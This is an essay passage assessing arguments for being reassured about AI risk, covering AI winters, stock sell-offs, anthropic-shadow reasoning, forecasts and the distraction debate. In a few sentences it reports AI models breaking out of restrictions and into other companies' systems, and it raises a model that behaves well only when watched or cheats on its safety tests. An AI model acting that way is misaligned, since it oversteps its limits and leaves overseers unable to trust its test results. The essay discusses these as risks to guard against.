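People who read that God was in control were less likely to consider climate change a major problem, or to want policies against it, than people who read that humans were in control. They were also less likely to ask for information from the US agency that studies the climate. These differences were statistically significant but may have been small. With about 1,100 people in each group, a gap of roughly four percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question would have been significant.

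The comparison with people who read nothing is a better measure of reassurance. The article about human control raised concern more than the article about God's control lowered it, so telling people that God is in control calmed them less than the headline result suggests. Battiston and colleagues found a similar imbalance with AI and jobs, where the pessimistic statement influenced people more than the optimistic one.

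Climate change is a poor analogy for AI in one respect. Some people think God's control means that humans can't be changing the climate. In a 2016 poll described in NCSE's *Polling climate change and God*, 16% of Americans and 30% of evangelical and born-again Christians thought this was definitely or probably true. Nobody can deny in the same way that humans build AI, so a message about God's control has one less way to reduce concern about AI.

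The evidence about risk in general is weaker. The seven studies in *Anticipating divine protection* (2015) suggested that reminders of God made people more willing to take risks that involved nothing immoral, especially people who saw God as a protector. But Will Gervais and colleagues ran two preregistered replications in 2020 and found no sign of the effect.

No published study appears to ask people directly whether God would protect humanity from AI. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes the closest one, a survey of 1,409 Americans by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues. Nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. Billet randomly assigned each person to read about one of five kinds of global risk, including technological risks such as unregulated AI. People who believed more strongly that God or another supernatural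 force would end the world were less willing to support extreme action against the risk they read about. Those who expected humans to cause the end saw the risks as more serious.

The survey can't show that either belief caused these attitudes, and only about a fifth of the participants would have read about technology. Believing that God will end the world is also quite different from believing that he will save it. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* summarises the result as lower support for "preventive measures", but these included martial law and spending a massive part of the national budget, which plenty of people who worry about AI would also oppose.

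## Does hype always fade, and is the danger too far off to matter?

People who expect no help from God or nature may still expect AI to fade like other crazes. AI has disappointed its backers before, every prophecy of the end of the world has failed, and many experts think advanced AI is decades away. These claims are all roughly true, but it is hard to get from them to the conclusion that nobody needs to worry now.

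### Two winters, and perhaps a third

AI researchers have twice raised great hopes and then lost much of their funding, in periods known as "AI winters". *A brief history of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2021) dates the first boom from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Soon afterwards, a program called the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on logic. But most early programs succeeded only on toy problems. Researchers wrongly assumed that bigger problems needed only faster computers and more memory. As problems get bigger, the number of possibilities to search can grow far faster than any computer's speed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's research council that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. The government then stopped funding AI at most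 British universities, and American military funders began to demand timetables.

The second boom, in the 1980s, came from expert systems, programs that applied rules learned from human specialists. MYCIN used about 600 rules to diagnose blood infections and did it about as well as experts. R1, which configured orders for computers, helped its owner add $40 million in revenue in about four years. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by the end of the decade, then collapsed when companies couldn't deliver what they had promised. As Melanie Mitchell notes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the researcher Drew McDermott warned in 1984 of a backlash in which "you can't get money for anything connected with AI". The backlash arrived roughly five years later. Some researchers became so wary of the term "AI" that they called their work "informatics".

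So two booms out of two faded. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns a record like this into a probability. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens next time is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

For two fades in two booms, that is 3/4, or 75%. The rule treats every possible underlying chance of a fade, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely at the start. Two fades make the high values more likely but don't rule out the middling ones. (For readers who know calculus: if *p* is the underlying chance, the average of *p*³ is 1/4 and the average of *p*² is 1/3, and dividing the first by the second gives 3/4.)

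That leaves a 25% chance that the present boom doesn't fade. In the earlier example with four 50% links, lowering the capability link to 25% halves the total risk, to about 3.1%. We would need a record of 124 booms, all of which faded, to bring that link below the 0.8% needed for reassurance.

Even this gives the argument too much credit, because it treats a winter as the end of AI, and both winters ended. During the second one, several groups returned to backpropagation, which is now the main method for training neural networks. A third winter might delay advanced AI by ten or fifteen years and leave researchers with better methods.

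### Which booms should count?

The 75% also depends on what is counted. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) treats the history of AI as many overlapping hype cycles rather than a few big ones. It puts published charts of AI's summers and winters on a single scale, and none of them shows a boom in the semantic web, an effort to make web pages readable by machines. Counting every such fashion would make the list longer, and treating AI as a major new technology, like the railways, would make it very different.

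| What to count | Booms | Faded | Chance that the next one fades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two big AI booms | 2 | 2 | 75% |
| Smaller AI fashions (invented figures) | 10 | 9 | 83% |
| Railways, electricity, radio, cars, personal computers, the internet | 6 | 0 | 12.5% |

The last row is biased in AI's favor. People remember railways better than airships, so a list of famous technologies leaves out most of the failures. But the list does include technologies that survived a crash. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) points out that investors badly overvalued many internet companies in the late 1990s, and that search, online shopping and cloud computing still became central to the economy.

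Laplace's rule is meant for cases where we know only the count, and we know much more than that about AI. The first boom ended because its methods didn't work on larger problems, whereas language models have improved largely because developers made them larger. Expert systems needed people to write their rules, while language models learn from data. Customers also pay for AI now. Wang and Chen report that the chipmaker Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in a single quarter, more than the whole AI industry of the 1980s ever did.

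There is still a reasonable case for expecting another AI winter. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models how demand for a new technology spreads through a network of people. In the model, suppliers race to meet growing demand, overshoot and go bust. Demand then recovers quickly, which sets off a boom that is generally larger than the last and ends in a larger bust. Disillusionment, new regulation or stalled technology could start the collapse. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model that implies about $765 billion of capital spending on AI in 2026. Spending on that scale needs patient investors, which makes a collapse plausible. But the network model predicts a cycle, so anyone reassured by the prospect of a bust should also expect a bigger boom after it.

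### What a falling share price measures

A sell-off in AI stocks may suggest that AI is overrated, and perhaps that the danger is too. Investors became much less patient in the autumn of 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite reached a record on October 6. A month later, after midterm voters backed limits on data centres, it had fallen more than 10%, and the broader S&P 500 dropped 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). On December 4 the Nasdaq lost another 2.4%, and Nvidia lost 7.8% (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*).

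A share price is roughly what investors will pay today for a company's future profits, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to how capable AI is. Suppose a company will earn $100 a year forever. If investors want a return of 5% a year, they will pay $2,000 for it. If interest rates rise and they want 6%, they will pay about $1,667, a fall of 17%, even though the company hasn't changed. US interest rates did rise in late summer. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) mentions them along with tighter financing, doubts about the return on AI spending, and fear that the Democrats' election victory would delay data centres. One fund manager told Reuters there was "no question" that AI would transform the world in the long run, but that this didn't justify the price of every AI share.

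Meanwhile, AI systems kept improving. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Four days after the crash of November 5, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 and beat the previous record by 5 points, according to Epoch's newsletter of November 11. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Epoch also runs FrontierMath, a mathematics test whose hardest set of problems is called Tier 4. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, the technology site QbitAI reported, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it had become too easy to be useful for comparing the best models.

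A sceptic can reasonably question how well such scores predict performance outside a test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on long, messy ones. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon match skilled people at everything, and it doesn't depend on how the Nasdaq has performed.

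The market is somewhat informative. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target, after a muted response to its newest model. So customers may not be getting much extra value from the latest improvements. A long slump would also slow future progress, because developers need data centres. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the capacity that the US expects to add in 2028. But such a delay would affect only future systems, and existing models still work as well as they did in October.

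Before the sell-off, Wang and Chen concluded that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some areas, such as highly valued private AI companies and speculative data centres. Very capable AI could even hurt the companies that sell it, if competition forced their prices down.

Publicity also rises and falls separately from capability. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) counts at least one wave of alarm about AI safety a year since the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Each wave passed, and the systems were more capable when the next one began.

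### Hoaxes and sales pitches

One of those waves came in September 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into systems at the company Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". That month, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Some critics of AI companies suspect that talk of doom serves the companies' interests. It makes their products sound very powerful, which could attract investors or persuade governments to pass rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

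A hoax requires people who know that what they are saying is false. Some executives may be exaggerating, but a researcher who resigns from Anthropic to warn people about AI is unlikely to be promoting its products. Many worried academics have nothing to sell. More than three-quarters of the experts in Field's survey thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although people can be sincere and still be wrong.

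The marketing theory may well be true of some companies. Suppose the head of an AI company would warn of disaster whether or not the danger was real, because warnings are good for business. Her warning would then be no evidence either way, and listeners should be as worried as they were before they heard it. Becoming less worried would make sense only if she were more likely to give the warning when there was no danger. Similarly, a man who sells smoke alarms has a motive to tell people that their houses could burn down, but house fires do happen, and the fire brigade is an independent source on how often.

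People who make optimistic claims about AI can also have a motive for making them. The political fund with close ties to OpenAI that promotes AI's economic benefits has at least as clear an interest in what voters believe. If a financial motive were enough to refute a claim, it would refute AI companies' optimistic claims as well as the gloomy ones.

Sinha's own criticism is more careful. Sinha argues that both the panic over rogue machines and utopian hype use mythological language, which distorts people's understanding and directs their concern at the wrong things. Sinha may be right about the language, but someone who agreed could describe the Hugging Face incident in plain terms, as software that got past its restrictions and into other people's computers, and would still have to decide how much it mattered.

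### Does survival show that we are safe?

The failure of every past prediction of human extinction doesn't show that the risk is low. If one had come true, nobody would have been left to record it, so survivors will always find that past predictions were wrong, however dangerous their world is.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this distorts estimates of the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Suppose each generation faces a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives only one eruption in ten. Each generation then has a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that life survives and a 45% chance of extinction. Survivors who study the rocks will therefore find eruptions in about one in eleven generations (5 in 55), but the true rate is 5.5 times as high. The "shadow" is the set of histories that ended in extinction,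 which no one is left to observe.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks this is a mistake. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024), he accepts that if the true rate were one in two, survivors would find a record of about one in eleven. But that doesn't mean people who find one eruption in eleven generations should suspect a rate of one in two, because at that rate they would almost certainly not be there. The chance of having exactly one eruption in eleven generations and surviving it is about 0.05% if the rate is one in two and about 3.9% if it is one in eleven, so the record favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1.

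Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the earth's history but was never in danger herself. She could have discovered that life on earth had died out, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow and she would take the observed rate at face value. A person on earth has the same geological evidence, and Thomas sees no reason why being the one on earth should change the estimate. A commenter on the forum post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* makes a similar point about a coin. If heads sometimes leads somebody to paint a tile red, we can still estimate the coin's bias by counting heads, and the colour of the tile adds nothing. Thomas expects some philosophers to reject one of his assumptions, about how to reason about chances that affect how many people exist, but his argument about the evidence still seems right.

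If he is right, our survival so far is reassuring about natural disasters. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and Thomas cites a calculation that this record favors an annual extinction risk of 1 in 100 million over a risk of 7 in 100,000 by a factor of a million. But the record is little reassurance about AI for either side of this dispute, because there was no advanced AI during that time. Thomas himself says that we have little evidence about new kinds of technological catastrophe.

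The failed prophecies are some reason to doubt new ones. After 100 failures in a row, Laplace's rule gives the next prophecy a chance of just under 1% of coming true. As with the AI booms, though, the answer depends on which predictions are counted. Many of the failed predictions came from readings of scripture or the positions of planets, while the warnings about AI come from arguments about how developers train it, which people can examine. Some predicted disasters also don't happen because people act on the warnings. In the 1970s chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, and governments later agreed to phase the gases out, so the ozone layer's survival doesn't show that the chemists were wrong.

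### Forecasts of advanced AI

About a fifth of the people who rejected the 2023 extinction statement said that AI wasn't dangerous yet or wouldn't be soon, and many experts do expect advanced AI to take decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AI that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI would have to do this on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

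A median date does not mean that nothing will happen before then. The experts also gave a 25% chance of such AI by 2039, again assuming that it comes this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a one in five chance within 13 years, which is too high to dismiss.

An AI system could also be dangerous without meeting the panel's definition. One that could break into almost any computer but was very bad at family law would not meet it, and neither would one that did everything brilliantly but cost six times as much as a person.

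Other forecasters expect faster progress. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that the group's researchers moved their forecasts later during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) shortened the expected wait slightly more. Part of that forecast concerns an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This is a much narrower achievement than beating professionals at every desk job, so the two groups disagree by less than their dates suggest. Since careful forecasters have changed their dates in both directions within two years, it is unwise to rely heavily on any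 single forecast, including a reassuring one.

### The best case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more interesting argument than simply predicting that advanced AI will arrive late. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They separate the invention of new methods, the development of products, and people's adoption of those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. In Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, language models are an example of an invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. Individuals who make simple apps with AI are early adopters, and society adapts last.

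The first factory owners to buy electric motors gained little until they redesigned their factories around many small motors instead of one big engine. Medicine may have a similar bottleneck. AI might speed up the search for new drugs, but Kapoor and colleagues note that clinical trials would still take years.

If the effects of AI arrive this slowly, people will have many chances to notice problems and correct them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later summary of the thesis, holds that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. This argument is a better reason not to fear a sudden catastrophe than any argument about AI winters or share prices, and it doesn't depend on AI staying weak.

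The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes both the slow spread and the speed limits. The Hugging Face incident is also a problem for the thesis, since a model that escapes from a test environment can cause trouble before anyone has released it. Speed limits also don't slow everyone equally. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors before it relies on a new system, but a criminal can start using one the day it appears. Some of AI's harms may therefore spread faster than its benefits.

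Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing what they see as the median outcome and haven't tried to attach probabilities. Most concern about catastrophe is about outcomes much worse than the median. A person could accept their picture as the most likely one and still think there was a 5% chance of something much faster.

Their position has also become less reassuring. In a talk in July 2026, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). By November he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani were starting a research organisation, partly to measure progress towards that kind of self-improvement. They expect AI's abilities to keep increasing quickly and think that adapting will take "dramatic institutional change". These leading advocates of slow change want people to use the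 extra time to do much more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand the harm AI does.

### How late can preparation start?

People who say advanced AI is too far off to matter usually mean that we can deal with it when it gets closer. That works only if the time between the first clear warning and the arrival of advanced AI is longer than the time needed to prepare. Suppose it takes 13 years to work out how to test dangerous systems, train inspectors and pass laws in enough countries. Suppose too that an unmistakable warning sign appears 5 years before advanced AI does. People who wait for the sign will finish preparing 8 years too late, whether advanced AI arrives in 2040 or 2090.

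People could instead start at a fixed date. If preparation takes 13 years, the forecasts of the median expert give these chances of being too late:

| Work starts | Work finishes | Chance that the AI has already arrived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 2039 | 20% |
| 2037 | 2050 | 40% |
| 2052 | 2065 | 60% |

The 13 years for preparation is an assumption, chosen only to match the dates in the survey. If preparation took 2 years and the warning came 5 years ahead, waiting would be sensible. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy object that safety methods might take longer to develop than AI itself, and they compare waiting to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. This is possible, but anyone who uses it as an argument against waiting has to give a reason to think the work is slow.

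The best reason for waiting is that early work may be wasted. In 2015, when it was hard to guess what advanced AI would look like, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing specific safety mechanisms for it to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of the car. This argument is less persuasive now that researchers can study AI agents that write software and sometimes break out of their restrictions, although future systems may differ enough to make some of the work useless. Some preparation would be useful for almost any kind of AI. For example, a power company that can restart its grid by hand is better off whether an outage is caused by a rogue AI, a hacker or a storm.

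Waiting also requires a warning that people will recognise. One candidate is the evaluation group METR's measure of the longest software tasks, timed by how long they take a human expert, that an AI completes 80% of the time. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

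## Does worrying about future AI distract from present harms?

Someone who expects advanced AI to come slowly, or not at all, can argue that limited time and money should go to the harm AI is already doing rather than to a disaster that may never happen. For example, police have arrested innocent people after face-recognition software misidentified them. Other priorities were the most common reason people gave for rejecting the 2023 extinction statement, at 36%, though the priorities they named were often problems outside AI, such as war and climate change.

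This argument does not dispute any step in the case for concern about advanced AI. A doctor may be right to set a patient's broken arm before examining a lump that might be cancer, but that order is not evidence about whether the lump is malignant. The argument can still reassure people because it gives them something else to think about, and they can easily go from thinking "let's discuss this risk later" to thinking "this risk is probably nothing". It often comes with an accusation that the people who warn of extinction profit from the fear, which gives anyone who believes it a reason to stop listening.

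### Why critics call it a distraction

In June 2023, the month after the extinction statement, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Nature*'s editors thought such talk encouraged nations to race each other, which attracted investment and weakened the case for regulation. They also thought it let a small group of technology executives dominate the debate.

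Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, similarly sees the warnings as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies, according to Swoboda and colleagues. When the 2023 letter calling for a pause cited her paper, she and her co-authors objected. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

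Their main reason is that stories about machines with their own goals leave out the people and companies responsible for present harms. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations". For example, if a bank's software wrongly refuses loans to Black applicants, the bank chose that software and a regulator can fine it.

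Alex Hanna and Emily Bender list many present harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, including discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft by management software, and the traumatic work of labelling violent material so that chatbots avoid it. They also call the danger of extinction "imagined". If they are right, worrying about extinction wastes time even if it doesn't distract from present harms. But they support this claim partly by comparing language models to Magic 8 Balls that cannot reason, and the mathematical results of 2026 make that comparison very hard to defend.

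A person can accept David Thorstad's version of the distraction argument and still think that extinction is a serious possibility. In *Blog update* (2024), he grants that efforts to reduce existential risk have "important benefits" and lists distraction among their harms. He told the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that concern about extinction had captured the term "AI safety", and that this made it harder to get money and attention for other dangers, such as military uses of AI or foreign governments stealing information on a large scale.

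### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct what they call the Distraction Argument as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI causes today.

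The conclusion is that it does distract. For each of the four effects, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Their answers to the first two questions are:

| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More hype and investment | Yes, funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation |
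| Executives dominate the debate | Partly, but academics and campaigners signed the same warnings | Their existing money and power are a likelier cause |
| Companies frame the debate around future risks | Little evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Apparently not, since new laws covered deepfakes and other current problems | The evidence points the other way |

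On the third question, they accept that pressure for self-regulation could distract lawmakers, but they note that companies in many industries push for self-regulation. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Investment might fund work on both present and future harms.

They also reject the second premise, because attention isn't a fixed quantity and worry about one danger can make people notice others. They accept that some choices conflict. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data may help with present harms but do little about existential risk. Overall, they find the claims behind the argument "largely unsupported".

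That seems right about the 2023 debate, but some of their evidence is weak. To show that companies don't steer discussion towards the future, they cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers about agreements that restricted what staff could tell regulators. But a company could easily talk about distant dangers in public while discouraging its staff from reporting specific ones.

Their political evidence is also out of date. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and later that year California adopted a law about catastrophic risks from the most capable models.

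One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and campaigns on AI risk. His job doesn't refute the paper, just as an executive's shareholding doesn't refute the executive's warning. But it is a reason to check where the paper gives the benefit of the doubt, as it does in the OpenAI example.

Even if the Distraction Argument is sound, it justifies calm about advanced AI only with another premise, either that the danger is small or that nobody can usefully work on it yet. The claim that worrying about future AI distracts from present harms doesn't support either premise.

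### Would it be enough to fix human failings?

Some critics say that people are the real danger. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". On this view, disasters will come from careless developers, overconfident users, malicious leaders and weak regulators, so society should deal with those and leave superintelligence to novelists. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. Slightly condensed, it runs:

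1. AI can pose an existential risk only where human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant failings.
3. We have good reasons to reduce those failings anyway.
4. If all this is true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover.

"Frailty" here includes ignorance, bias, selfishness and the failures of whole organisations. The argument covers misuse better than most reassurances do, since misuse always involves a person. It also supports taking action. For example, a hospital that requires two people to approve every risky prescription protects patients from both tired doctors and faulty programs.

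Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise. Several research groups might each act sensibly but publish results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender of the premise could reply that failing to foresee the combination is also a human mistake. But if every mistake counts, the premise is true of any technology, and the advice amounts to avoiding whatever mistakes would cause a disaster.

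They also question whether people can overcome their failings well enough. This is a problem for the second premise, because a necessary condition can be hard to remove. House fires need oxygen, for example, but removing the air from a house isn't a practical way to prevent them. People have tried to cure selfishness and overconfidence for a very long time, and both are still with us.

The last premise is the one that would justify neglecting takeover scenarios, and it has the least support. To know which failings matter most, someone has to study how a disaster might happen. For instance, if a future system might behave well only when watched, it is dangerous to trust a good test result, but a regulator who had never considered that possibility would have no reason to stop doing so. Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity might get only one chance with a superintelligence. That claim, which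 they also use in their reply to the argument about checkpoints, depends on assumptions about superintelligence that critics dispute, but the need to know which mistakes to look for does not depend on them.

### An experiment with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments testing whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms, with 10,800 participants in total. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

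Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate dangers or its benefits. The rest saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Depending on the study, all participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

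The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings compared with seeing none, presumably in points on the scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses and corrected for the number of tests, because about three would look significant by chance even if headlines had no effect. An asterisk marks the results that remained significant.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
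| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

So the headlines made existential harm seem more possible, and they didn't consistently lower any rating of immediate harm. In the first study they even raised one. (Study 3 also asked about existential harm on a ten-point scale, where the rise of 0.31 was not significant after correction.)

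The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the best evidence for distraction, but its corrected P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In Study 3, which was meant partly as a replication, the rating rose slightly. The uncorrected P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans, but a small one is still possible.

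Participants also gave existential and immediate harms similar ratings for impact, which is odd if they were picturing everyone dying. A ten-point scale has little room above "very bad", and some participants may not have imagined extinction at all.

A forum post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded from the study that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". The experiment can't support such a broad conclusion, because participants could give every danger a ten, whereas legislatures and foundations have limited time and money. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news coverage. The critics were mainly worried about regulators, funders and journalists, whom these experiments didn't study.

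### Who gets the research, the press and the money?

Academic AI research has shifted towards safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking papers on AI ethics, which stayed between 5% and 7%. But the conferences nearly tripled in size over the same period, from 6,946 papers to 20,160. Even if ethics had fallen from 7% to 5%, the number of ethics papers would have doubled, from about 490 to about 1,010. Ethics research therefore grew alongside safety research, though it might have grown faster if safety research had not expanded.

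Silva is more concerned about what safety researchers leave out. Direct harm to society comes up in 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers. Race comes up in eight of the 2,182 safety papers and is the main subject of none. Part of this gap comes from the method. The classifier had to put each paper in a single category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper on racist chatbots would usually count as ethics. But that division does reflect how companies use the word "safety". Most of their published safety frameworks set no level of discrimination that would require them to act, though the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI company Cohere are exceptions.

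AI safety and AI ethics also have largely separate staff. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) found that more than 80% of collaborations across 6,442 papers stayed within one field. This makes it less likely that individual researchers are leaving work on bias for work on extinction risk, but it also means that neither group learns much from the other.

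Existential risk doesn't crowd out other AI risks in the press. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used a language model to extract 47,731 negative impacts of AI from news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of six categories, risks to society were the most common and existential risks were fifth, ahead only of environmental ones. The articles were all in English, and the balance may have changed since the alarms of 2026. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that coverage of nearly every kind of risk varied by country.

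Politicians' attention has shifted both away from existential risk and toward it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that two international meetings in 2023 and 2024 concentrated on safety, but that governments turned away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025. It supports that shift, arguing that resources are limited and other risks are more urgent, but insists that policymakers still need to understand the existential threat. Silva sees the opposite trend, citing official announcements from California and New York later in 2025. Nobody appears to have counted how much legislative time each concern has received since then, so the claim that one has crowded out the other in legislatures remains untested.

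The evidence of competition is clearest in philanthropy. Thorstad told the podcast Into AI Safety that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, had shifted hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, from causes such as global health to AI safety. Its host, Jacob Haimes, estimated that all funders together spent about $180 million on AI safety in 2024. One foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave about $136 million of that and roughly twice as much to global health. These figures are rough, and some are well below Thorstad's, but they show that a donor with a fixed budget has to choose between causes.

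However, the money Thorstad describes came mostly from other good causes, not from work on biased algorithms. Both groups of critics have very little money compared with private investment in AI, which was about $150 billion in the same year, more than 800 times what funders spent on safety.

### When budgets really do compete

Price proposes the rule that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and he suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could threaten the whole species. He thinks Nature's editors ignored this rule when they dismissed the warnings.

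The usual objection is that anyone could then demand our attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That is a good answer, but his rule only helps us decide which dangers to look into, not how to divide a budget, which depends on what the next dollar would achieve.

Thorstad puts the cost of saving a life through global health work at $5,000, so $10 million would save about 2,000 people. Spending the same sum on preventing extinction would match this, counting only the eight billion people alive now, if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in four million (2,000 ÷ 8 billion). No one can measure a change that small, even if it sounds easy to achieve, and a research grant might have no effect or even speed up dangerous work. Two people who agree that the risk is 5% could therefore disagree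 about where the money should go.

This is a much better argument for putting present problems first than the claim about distraction. It is also less convenient for critics who care mainly about AI, because work on biased software would also have to compete with malaria nets. They can answer that a society owes something extra to people its own institutions treat unjustly, and that reason doesn't depend on counting lives.

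AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on present harms, says in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously and rejects only the idea that human-level AI should be the sole focus.

Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Incident reporting is one measure that serves both purposes. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database already collect cases of harm, and Allaham and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers could have prevented many harms if they had known what similar systems had done. An office that investigates why software refused thousands of people a loan needs much the same powers as one that investigates why an AI agent broke out of its test environment. Both must be able to obtain records from a company, question its engineers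 and warn other users.

How much a reporting system helps each side depends on what it covers. Existing databases rely heavily on news stories, so they miss incidents inside laboratories that journalists never hear about. A law that requires reports only of potential catastrophes would leave out the loan applicants, while one that covers only harm to the public would leave out a model that cheats on its safety tests before release, when it is still easy to correct.

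## Are companies, experts and governments already taking care of it?

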